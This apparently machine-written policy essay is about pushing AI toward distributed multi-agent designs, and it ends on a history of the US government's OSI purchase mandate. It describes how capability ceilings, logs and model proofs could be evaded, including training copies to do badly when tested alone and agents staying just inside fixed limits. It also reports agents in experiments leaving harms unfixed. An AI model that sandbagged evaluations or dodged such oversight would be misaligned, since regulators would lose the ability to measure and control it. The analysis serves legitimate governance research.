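# Steering AI toward distributed designs through policy, procurement and standards

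## What would be steered, and who decides it now

The architecture of an AI system is how its makers divide its capability among parts, how those parts communicate, and who controls each one. In a monolithic design, the capability lies mainly in one model under one operator. In a distributed design, it comes from several separately limited agents or services working together. An agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, usually by calling software tools or other agents. Some people who work on AI safety would prefer general AI capability to arrive in distributed form, because they expect many limited, separately controlled parts to be easier to watch, correct and stop than one very capable model. Could governments, buyers, standards bodies or the AI companies themselves push the industry toward such designs?

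To produce a financial analysis report in a monolithic design, one model searches for news and company filings, extracts the revenue and income figures, writes and runs code to find the trends, and drafts the text. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the distributed version, in which an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the pieces to agents and combines the results. A search agent finds the news and filings, a document agent extracts the figures, a coding agent analyses the trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary. Only the search agent needs the internet and only the coding agent needs to run code, so an operator can limit each agent to the access its task requires.

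The example also shows how loosely people can use the word "distributed". One company could run all four agents on copies of the same model with every permission switched on, or four firms could each supply one agent and limit it. Both arrangements divide the work, but only the four-firm version divides the control, and most of the safety argument depends on control and limits. (How a rule could tell the two apart is a problem of its own.)

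### The case for distributed designs, and the main objection

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of a distributed future. Drexler starts from the way people actually produce AI, through research and development, whereas earlier writers had imagined a single agent that rewrites itself into superintelligence. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it will gradually automate and accelerate AI research. This self-improvement happens across a whole field of tools, and no single agent has to contain it. The result is a growing stock of services, each performing a bounded task. One of those services is developing new services, so the stock can expand until it covers practically everything, which is why the model is called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

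Translation is Drexler's example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, yet its job ends when it has produced the translation. Drexler expects the overall structure to add safety, because developers can test a stable product before release and one service can criticise another's proposals. He still sees risks, and the report devotes a section to them, including the help that such services would give to bad actors and to anyone who wants to build a dangerous general agent.

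Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar picture through economics. They hypothesize that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market grows for specialists and for the software that routes work among them. Shared protocols such as MCP and A2A make it cheaper to connect agents.

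The paper treats this prospect partly as a danger, since a patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing. But it also claims that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Overseers cannot easily inspect a model's internal reasoning, but they can regulate traffic between agents. For instance, they could let a code-running agent contact a data-holding agent only through a slow, monitored gateway. The argument rests on the system's structure and has no experimental support. The paper also concedes that the gateways and registers need some central administration, and that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

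Drexler offers one of the few direct arguments for deliberately promoting distributed designs rather than just expecting them. He treats the services model as both a description of current practice and a recommendation, and argues that guidelines for following it could improve the odds of a safe outcome without slowing developers down. He reasons, in part, that developers will adopt a safety strategy more readily if it fits the direction the industry is taking. This is sensible, but if the industry is already heading toward services, guidelines have little to add, and if it is heading toward unified agents, Drexler's reason for expecting easy adoption no longer holds.

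Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue for steering on other grounds. They want policy to support task-specific tools in place of general-purpose chatbots, which they blame for lost skills, concentrated economic power and environmental harm. One of their examples of a better path is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Steering toward such tools would require many of the same interventions as steering toward distributed designs, although separate tools would not be a distributed design in the full sense, since they need not be connected.

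Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler at length, stated the main objection in *Comments on CAIS*, which is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. He gives several reasons for the second claim. Many complex tasks do not split cleanly. An essayist, for example, keeps an overall impression of the subject in mind while writing every sentence. Different jobs also draw on the same faculties, so it is efficient to keep those faculties together. And systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to outperform systems whose divisions humans have specified. Ngo also doubts that the services would stay separate, because firms would gain by removing the humans between them. He agrees with Drexler that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less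 likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but they disagree about whether such a system could compete.

### Evidence on safety

The newest experiments do not support the idea that dividing work among agents makes a system safer by itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, about 30 times for each arrangement. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower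 for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points with the two weakest models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17.

The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents with one module each seldom tested the finished program and, when they saw harm, more often left it alone. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted repair removed 84% of the gap, though the same explanation worked less well for the recommender. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the work, which put responsibility for the whole back in one place.

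*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people, which comes closer to separate control. It tests up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team with one agent per researcher achieved 30%, or 7% when the agents could not communicate. Some of the loss came from agents doing nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, and 10% in teams of sixteen.

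Good rules closed the gap between teams and a single coordinator in some tasks. In a simulated clinic, three standing instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at booking urgent patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single coordinator's 84.3%. Having a team lead helped with the shared budget, and blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages helped in a group-ordering task. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that we can't assume a lead or agreed instructions will exist when different people's agents meet.

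Neither study tests what Drexler or Tomašev and colleagues propose. The agents were full-strength general models, with no limits on their abilities and no monitored gateways between them. The results count against division of labour alone as a safety measure, but they leave open whether real limits on each part would help.

### Evidence on performance and cost

Ngo's objection is partly a claim about performance, which researchers can test. They can measure the network gain, which is the share of tasks a group of agents solves minus the share its best single member solves. When every agent runs on the same model, researchers usually compare the group with one agent that has the same tools and a similar budget.

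*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison across 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks, three model families, and four team structures alongside the single agent. Teams helped most in financial analysis, the textbook example above, where an orchestrated team raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%, because agents could search different sources in parallel. The worst result was in step-by-step planning in the game Minecraft, where agents working independently cut the score from 0.568 to 0.170. Coordination overhead ranged from 58% to 515% of the single-agent baseline, depending on the structure. The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt above that. If the rule holds, teams will help on fewer tasks as models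 improve.

Later evidence is less favorable to teams. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, registered a test of the 45% rule in advance and ran it on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and task area and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by 28 points on average. Without the spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its median number of tokens (the chunks of text by which developers meter and price models). The models were fairly small, though, and the orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, a flaw disclosed in the paper, so a better team might have lost by less.

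Many of the older favourable results also rest on an uneven comparison. A debating team calls the model many times, so comparing it with one quick answer from one agent credits teamwork with gains that extra computation would have produced anyway. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single quick answer, the advantage disappeared once the lone agent could answer several times and take a vote. Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than voting or budget-matched baselines. In the data of Choi and colleagues (2025), for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five answers 74.7%.

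The same paper sets out when communication could help in principle. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared the material every agent sees, and X_1 to X_K the material each agent sees alone. If the private material carries no further information about Y (formally, I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0), exchanging messages cannot add any. Talking may still be a useful way to use computation, but agents can pool knowledge only if they know different things. Separately controlled agents often would, since each firm or department has its own data. Even then a gain is not guaranteed. In the paper's experiment with split evidence, debating agents scored below chance on four-choice questions.

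With the latest models, whether delegation helps depends on which model is delegating. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent builds a server for running AI models and is scored in dollars per hour of chip time. Neither of the two systems tested started a helper agent when the rules merely allowed it. When the rules required helpers, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 7.31 to 10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which handed out only small pieces of work, fell from 9.70 to 2.09. This is a single task, but it shows that a team can still beat a strong single agent.

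### Who chooses, and what pushes them

No single authority decides how AI systems divide their work. Model developers decide how much capability to put into one model, and they also write the software that lets it call helpers. Cloud firms decide which models and agent-building tools to offer their customers. Application builders decide whether to send a job to one model or split it up, and large customers choose among the results or write their own requirements into contracts. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, stress that today's dominant models reflect business models and interface choices, not just technical progress. That is a reason to think the outcome could have been different, but not that it is easy to change.

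Cost gives these people reasons both for and against distributed designs. For a given job, a team usually costs more than one agent. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) reports a test of 42 assignments in which a multi-agent workflow conformed to requirements exactly as well as a single agent but cost 2.64 times as much. But small models are cheap, which is a reason to send them the easy work. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, puts the average cost of an attempt at about $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and 1.4 cents with GPT-6 Luna. Luna is much weaker, scoring 14 to 38 on the benchmark's various measures against Astra's 61 to 75. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 59 to 73 at 19 cents an attempt, is awkward for the patchwork hypothesis, because a buyer who finds the top model too expensive can get most of its performance from a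 cheaper generalist without assembling specialists.

Developers do build teams of agents when speed or scale matters more than cost. Coding tools now ship with groups of agents that share a task list, and Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics came from a large number of agents working together. The market therefore already supplies a form of distribution, typically many capable agents under one operator, but it gives developers much less reason to limit each agent or to place the agents under separate control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks add cost and delay, the agents that carry them lose business to those that do not. Anyone who wants the safer kind of distribution would have to give developers a reason to build it.

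### The means of steering

A lever, in what follows, is a means of influencing design choices. Five are available:

- regulation, meaning binding legal requirements on those who build, sell or use AI systems;
- procurement, which is purchasing by governments, including the conditions they write into contracts;
- interoperability rules, which oblige makers to let their products work with those of others;
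- protocols, the shared sets of rules by which separate systems exchange messages;
- company commitments, in which a firm promises to build, or not to build, in a certain way.

A requirement under any of these can be a design rule, which says how a maker must build a product, or an outcome rule, which says what the product must achieve and leaves the design open. For the financial report, a design rule might forbid any single agent from both reading client accounts and sending messages outside the firm. An outcome rule might require that no client data leak, which a bank could achieve with one well-guarded model. Design rules therefore steer architecture directly, at the risk that the rule-maker has picked the wrong design. Outcome rules steer it only if one architecture meets them more cheaply than the others.

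Standards can have some of the same effects without legal force. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body or a government has adopted. A de facto standard prevails because most of the market uses it, whether or not it was formally adopted, and the two can conflict. Timing also matters because of lock-in, where switching designs costs so much that an early choice persists. Lock-in would protect whichever design took hold early, distributed or monolithic.

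## How a rule could define and check a distributed design

Any rule that favours distributed designs needs a definition that a court can apply and an inspector can check. Four hypothetical examples show why such a definition is hard to write.

- The model with tools: one strong model calls a search engine, a code runner and a payment service, all of which belong to outside companies.
- The copies: one firm runs 100 copies of a strong model and instructs some to plan, some to write code and some to review it.
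- The router: one firm builds a dozen smaller specialist models, plus a router that sends each job to the right one.
- The market: agents belonging to several firms buy services from one another. Each does a narrow job, and several run on the same mid-sized model, which their owners rent from one developer.

The copies and the model with tools are both monolithic, because nearly all the capability lies in one model under one operator. The market is distributed. The router falls in between, since it divides the capability but leaves all the control with one firm.

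### Six candidate criteria

The table shows whether each specimen would count as distributed if a rule used one criterion alone.

| Criterion | Model with tools | Copies | Router | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Separate weights | No | No | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Separate control | Yes (wrong) | No | No | Yes |
| Capability ceiling for each part | No | No | Yes | Yes |
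| Open interfaces | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| Readable messages | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Independent shutdown | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes |

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Requiring separate weights would exclude the market, because firms that rent the same model share its weights even if they share nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues expect some groups of agents to be copies of one base model, and suggest that this may reduce misalignment within the group. The firm with 100 copies could also meet the requirement without making its design much more distributed, by giving each copy a little extra training so that their weights differ slightly.

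Separate control gives the right result for the copies and the market, but the model with tools also passes because outside companies control its tools. A drafter could exclude simple tools but would then have to define when a tool becomes an agent, and a modern search engine may contain its own language model. The router also gains nothing under this criterion by dividing its capability.

A capability ceiling limits what any part can do alone. It doesn't clearly misclassify any of the specimens, but it doesn't distinguish the router from the market. A single small chatbot would also pass unless the rule also required several parts working together. The ceiling's effect depends largely on whether it limits abilities or permissions. If the firm with 100 copies cut its coders off from the internet, they would satisfy a ceiling on permissions, but each would keep the full model's abilities,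 and one wrong setting could restore the access.

Open interfaces and readable messages are weak evidence of how a system divides its capability. A single model can call its tools through a published protocol, and 100 copies of one model can write to each other in plain English. But firms in a market may encrypt their messages to protect trade secrets. Both features would still help an inspector, so they are better as extra conditions than as part of the definition.

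A requirement for independent shutdown is also too easy to meet. The firm can stop any one of its copies, and the other 99 will carry on. In the market, every owner can stop its own agent, but perhaps nobody can stop a job that has spread across many agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any stop mechanism to track the sub-tasks that agents have passed to others. A rule would have to require a way to stop the whole system as well as a switch for each part.

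Two of the criteria, a ceiling on each part's ability and separate control, are enough to classify all four examples. The model with tools and the copies exceed the ceiling, the router stays within it but lacks separate control, and the market satisfies both criteria. A rule-maker who cared only about limiting each part's ability could accept the router.

The definition must also exclude mixture-of-experts models, whose name suggests a team. In such a model, only some sections of the network, called experts, work on each token. The developer trains the experts together as one network. They pass numbers to each other instead of messages, one operator runs them all, and no expert can answer a question alone. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters (weights) and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. A ceiling on the parameters in use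 at any moment would therefore treat it as a 16-billion-parameter model.

### Two measures

A ceiling and a test of control both need numbers. For capability, a rule could use the network gain, G = S_group − max(S_i), which is the group's score minus its best member's score. In an invented example, 100 copies together solve 80% of the tasks and the best copy alone solves 72%. The gain is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08, so almost all of the capability is present in one copy. If a team of specialists also solves 80%, but its best member alone solves only 45%, the gain is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35.

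The result depends on the choice of tasks. On a test made up only of bookkeeping, a bookkeeping specialist might do as well alone as the whole team. The result also depends on the budget, as the uneven comparisons in the older debate studies showed, so a rule would have to specify both the tasks and the budget.

A rule could measure control with the sum of squared shares, H = Σ s_i², where s_i is the share of the system that operator i controls. Competition authorities use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. Four operators with invented shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A single operator gives H = 1.0, the maximum, so the router would combine a high network gain with the highest possible concentration.

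Deciding what to count is difficult. If the firms with 40% and 30% rent their model from the same developer, their shares merge when H is calculated by model, and H rises to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If a single orchestrator assigns all the work, one might argue that control is not divided at all. Tomašev and colleagues recommend preventing any single agent, orchestrator, owner or group of agents from gaining an outsized share of power and computing resources, which suggests calculating H at each of those levels and using the highest result.

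Their paper also proposes ways to recognise a patchwork AGI. The main criterion, which resembles the network gain, is that a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general intelligence. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also watch the map of contacts between members for stable, busy clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core".

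Each of these is hard to observe. General ability may build up gradually, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest following trends as well as thresholds. Agents can copy themselves, disappear and return, or act through proxies, which makes the network hard to map. People may also supply some of the missing skills. The proposal also creates a problem for steering, because a large network gain would be evidence of compliance under a rule that favours distributed designs, but a warning sign under these criteria. A rule that rewarded the gain without limiting what the whole group can do could encourage what Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to catch.

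### What an inspector could check today

An inspector would probably start with design diagrams, contracts, ownership records and the list of permissions for each agent. These documents are the best evidence of who controls what, since control is largely a matter of law and contract, but the firms under inspection write them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that existing compute thresholds also rely on developers' self-reported figures. Inspectors can check some of the information in these documents by visiting data centres, which Ansari rates as possible now, though visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

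Message logs record which agents contacted each other, what they asked for and which tools they used. An inspector could use these logs to map the network and see whether one orchestrator directs everything. Logging is ordinary technology, but operators do not always use it. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, have to switch on the logging of model calls, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Tomašev and colleagues propose a standard format that covers prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's surroundings, in a ledger that links each entry cryptographically to the one before. The links would expose later changes, but they can't show that the operator recorded every message.

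Testing each agent alone is the most direct way to check a capability ceiling, and the network gain cannot be calculated without it. The inspector gives the agent the test tasks with a fixed set of tools and a fixed budget. Developers and outside evaluators already test models in a similar way, and governments have graded computer products before, for instance under the Orange Book, the US defence department's security criteria of the 1980s. A high score shows that an agent exceeds the ceiling, but a low score is weaker evidence that it complies, because the inspector may have prompted it badly or its developer may have trained it to do worse when alone.

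The inspector also needs to know that customers get the same agent that passed the test. Under a rule on architecture, a firm might declare four modest specialists and secretly answer every request with one large model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services, used in 187 academic papers, that claim to resell access to leading models. Its closer audit of three found evidence consistent with false claims about which model was served at some endpoints.

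Several tests for this kind of substitution need only the text of the replies, but most are easy to defeat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell models from their quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because the operator can instruct it to give a different one. An operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, but many providers do not release them.

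*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does better with text alone. Its test measures how surprising each reply would be if the declared model had written it. It then adjusts one setting for the whole batch, to allow for honest differences in how providers run a model, and counts the replies that still look unusual. The test flags the service if there are more of these than honest providers would produce. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote one reply in ten, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It almost never caught the substitute when that was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with long replies. The test also requires the declared model's weights, so a regulator would need access to them for closed models.

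Checks can be much more sensitive with the operator's help. MATS, a research and mentoring programme, describes a method, Activation-DiFR, that compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. The method distinguishes a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly using two tokens of output.

### Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the operator about which model it runs. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a research prototype called FlashProve. The operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each reply, and anyone with the commitment can check that the reply came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance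 with limits on the pace of AI development. They could also help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The prototype is too slow for routine use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The team used a computer to prove the protocol's main security properties, but does not guarantee that the running code matches the protocol exactly. FlashProve also handles only short texts and mixture-of-experts models, and it does not check random sampling, which many services use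 to choose each token.

Solberg's Sable covers whole replies, including the sampling. This costs 41 to 50 times as much as computing the replies, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits auditors of open models. The operator must serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For one model, that version's first-choice token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

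Other researchers save work by checking only a sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a check that takes the client about 12 milliseconds, while an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to generate a proof for a model of 7 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) spot-checks the ordinary floating-point arithmetic that commercial services use, so it needs no special version of the model. So far Song has run the complete procedure only on small models.

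For a rule on architecture, proofs would be most useful for detecting hidden sharing of weights. If ten supposedly separate agents all answered under the same commitment, an inspector would know that they ran on the same weights. But a firm could get a new commitment by changing a single weight, so different commitments don't show that two models differ meaningfully. Proofs of training, which would show how a developer made a model, might help with that. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests one such method on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, and Ansari rates proof of training as still needing research and development.

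Hardware attestation takes fewer resources to run. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, measures the software loaded into it and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer put there. An inspector could use the report to confirm that a particular agent ran with particular code and weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it co-hosted, finds current versions generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Ansari also judges that attestation needs more development before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

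Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. Song objects that this means trusting the maker's keys and firmware, and that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 chip is meant to protect against. The operator under inspection usually has physical possession of the machine and so could attempt such an attack.

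The AViD account also covers sensors that record power use, whose readings are harder for an operator to fake from inside a data centre. These readings are coarse. They may distinguish one type of work from another, but are unlikely to show how many agents are running or who owns them. None of these technical methods can establish who has the right to change an agent or switch it off, so evidence of control will still come mainly from contracts and ownership records.

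### How a firm could get round the definition

The simplest evasion is nominal splitting, in which a firm divides a system on paper but runs it as before. If a firm split its 100 copies equally among ten subsidiaries, H would fall from 1.0 to 0.10, well below the 0.30 for four independent operators. The remedy is to trace each subsidiary to its ultimate owner. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would reveal that the subsidiaries share an owner, but not that a nominally independent firm depends on a single supplier that can dictate its terms.

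An operator could also split a model physically. Operators already spread the layers of a large model over many chips, and they could call each group of chips a separate part. Measuring the network gain would not reveal the problem. A slice of a network solves no tasks alone, so if the whole model solves 80% of them, the gain is 0.80, far higher than for the real team of specialists. Each part would also fall below any capability ceiling. The definition therefore needs to require that every part can do some useful job on its own, which would also exclude the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model.

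A developer could also train one model to imitate a team. It would record a planner, a coder and a reviewer at work, then train the model on the transcripts until it could write all three parts. The logs would look like those of a real team, but no separate models would have to coordinate. If Ngo is right about unified systems, this would improve performance. An inspector could ask for each role to run as a separate process with its own permissions, and for proof of which weights produced each message. The developer could still meet these demands by running three slightly altered copies of the same model, and only testing each copy in isolation would then show that it can do all three jobs.

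A firm that knows the threshold can also tune its system to pass those tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a law requires a network gain of at least 0.30. The firm with 100 copies could train them to do badly when they work alone, lowering the best copy's score from 72% to 50%. The gain would become 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, although the group would be exactly as capable as before. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just inside any fixed limit, and recommend hidden measures that change over time, as in financial audits. A law cannot keep the duty secret, since firms have to know what to build, but it could publish the threshold and hide the test tasks.

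Proofs that rely on sampling have a similar weakness. Under Song's default settings, an operator could skip or replace just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work the proof requires by about 6.6.

A narrower rule would avoid many of these problems. Like the design rule suggested earlier for the financial report, it could forbid particular combinations of access, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether the whole system is distributed. They could check most of this now by reading permission lists and logs and by trying to make an agent exceed its permissions. The rule would limit what each part can do, but one company could still own every part.

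## The order to buy OSI networks, and the switch to TCP/IP

A rule that inspectors can check works only if it also changes what people build and use. The US government has tried to set the architecture of computer networks in two ways. In 1983 its defence research agency, ARPA, moved its own network to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet now uses. From 1990 the Commerce Department required federal agencies to buy products that used a rival set, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The switch to TCP/IP lasted, but the government withdrew the OSI requirement within five years.

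Both attempts concerned how separate machines communicate, and OSI was also meant to divide control. In *The Internet That Wasn't*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, Russell (2013) traces OSI to a 1977 proposal from the British computer industry. The British wanted open standards partly so that other firms could compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies, which were planning their own networks.

### Layers, and why the two designs were incompatible

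OSI and TCP/IP both divide communication into layers. When one computer emails another, the top layer puts the message into a format that the other mail program can read. A transport layer checks that the whole message arrives, a network layer addresses and routes it, and the lowest layers carry the signal. Each layer uses the services of the one below and follows a protocol shared with the same layer on the other machine. Engineers can therefore change one layer without changing its neighbours, as *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile Users' Guide* (Boland, 1989) explains, but they have to make the same change on both machines.

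OSI and TCP/IP used different protocols for the same jobs, which mattered more than how many layers each had. OSI has seven layers, and TCP/IP is often drawn with four.

| Job | OSI protocol | TCP/IP protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Email | X.400 | SMTP |
| File transfer | FTAM | FTP |
| Remote login | Virtual Terminal | Telnet |
| Reliable delivery | Transport class 4 | TCP |
| Addressing and routing | CLNP | IP |

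A computer with only the OSI protocols could not exchange mail with one that had only TCP/IP. An agency with both kinds could install both sets of protocols on each machine, or use a gateway, a computer that translates between the two sets.

### How OSI took shape

The main technical dispute inside OSI, over datagrams and virtual circuits, began before the project did. In the early 1970s, many computer researchers favoured datagrams, which are packets that travel independently of one another. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which set up a connection first, as a telephone call does. An international group of researchers agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975, but the telephone industry's standards committee rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's first chairman, Vint Cerf, went to ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn directed development of TCP/IP within a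 small community of contractors. Many of the group's other members joined OSI.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up the British proposal and made Charles Bachman, an American database expert, chairman of the new committee. Bachman began with the seven-layer model, so that separate groups could work on separate layers. Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, and according to Russell all of them had market interests to protect. One US delegate later recalled that IBM's representatives skilfully exploited other people's quarrels. Each standard had to pass through four formal stages. The computer and telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, so they included both as options, which made OSI larger and more complex. ISO published the model as a standard in 1984, and standards for email,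 directories and other functions followed.

### The 1983 switch

By then ARPA had switched its own network, the ARPANET, to TCP/IP. In the early 1980s, ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the network's older protocol, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection.

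ARPA was in an unusually strong position because it ran the network its contractors depended on and had paid for working software before the deadline. Nobody could comply by buying TCP/IP and then continue using the old protocol, because that was no longer an option. But the order applied only to a small research community, and most organisations that later chose TCP/IP were under no such pressure.

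In 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that the Defense Department replace its newly installed TCP/IP with OSI, and the department agreed.

### The purchase requirement

OSI contained so many options that a buyer could not simply ask for "OSI". In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, brought together 19 government organisations to write a profile, a list of the protocols and options that products should include. The Commerce Department issued the profile, called the Government OSI Profile or GOSIP, as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146. Its first version covered email and file transfer over several kinds of network.

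According to Boland's guide, the government issued GOSIP in August 1988, the standard took effect in February 1989, and agencies had to follow it from August 1990. The standard's 1991 revision, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)*, dates the original to 24 August 1988 and the requirement to 15 August 1990. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, and *GOSIP Overview*, a 1991 guide for federal managers, both give the adoption date as February 1989, when the standard took effect.

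Officials hoped that federal spending would create a market for OSI products. *GOSIP Overview* projected $22.5 billion in government procurement in fiscal 1992 and predicted that vendors would have to offer compliant products to win a share. The Department of Defense memo *Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1988) made OSI an equal alternative to TCP/IP until August 1990, after which OSI would be the department's only mandatory set of protocols. The industry analysts Datapro (1991) still wrote that GOSIP was forcing TCP/IP into retirement.

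### Buying without using

The requirement was much weaker than these expectations. Cerf, by then writing for the board that oversaw the internet's development, and Kevin Mills of NIST had to correct a widespread belief that everyone would switch to OSI in August 1990. FIPS 146 applied to purchases of new networks and major upgrades, not to existing equipment, and agencies could buy other protocols for the same network. It set no date for anyone to stop using TCP/IP.

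Suppose an agency in 1991 had a TCP/IP network of 500 computers. It could normally add another 20 without considering GOSIP. If it built a new network for email, it had to specify X.400, but it could also buy TCP/IP mail software for the same machines. Staff would then use whichever program reached the people they wanted to write to. The agency would have complied with GOSIP even if nobody ever sent an X.400 message.

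The head of an agency could also grant a waiver if compliance would harm the agency's mission, or if it would cost the agency heavily without producing offsetting savings across the government. Agencies had to send waivers to NIST and notify Congress, but NIST could not enforce the standard, and Boland told agencies that they would have to "police" themselves. Ricker (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, repeats a network engineer's account of offices that bought TCP/IP off the shelf and called it an interim solution until they had money for OSI. Ricker warns readers to treat this second-hand memory with caution, but the rules gave agencies ample opportunity to do this.

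A purchase requirement for distributed AI could fail in the same way. An agency might buy both a system of limited, separately controlled agents and one powerful model, then send almost all its work to the model. To prevent this, the requirement would have to specify which work each system may do, and someone outside the agency would have to check the logs.

### Why agencies stayed with TCP/IP

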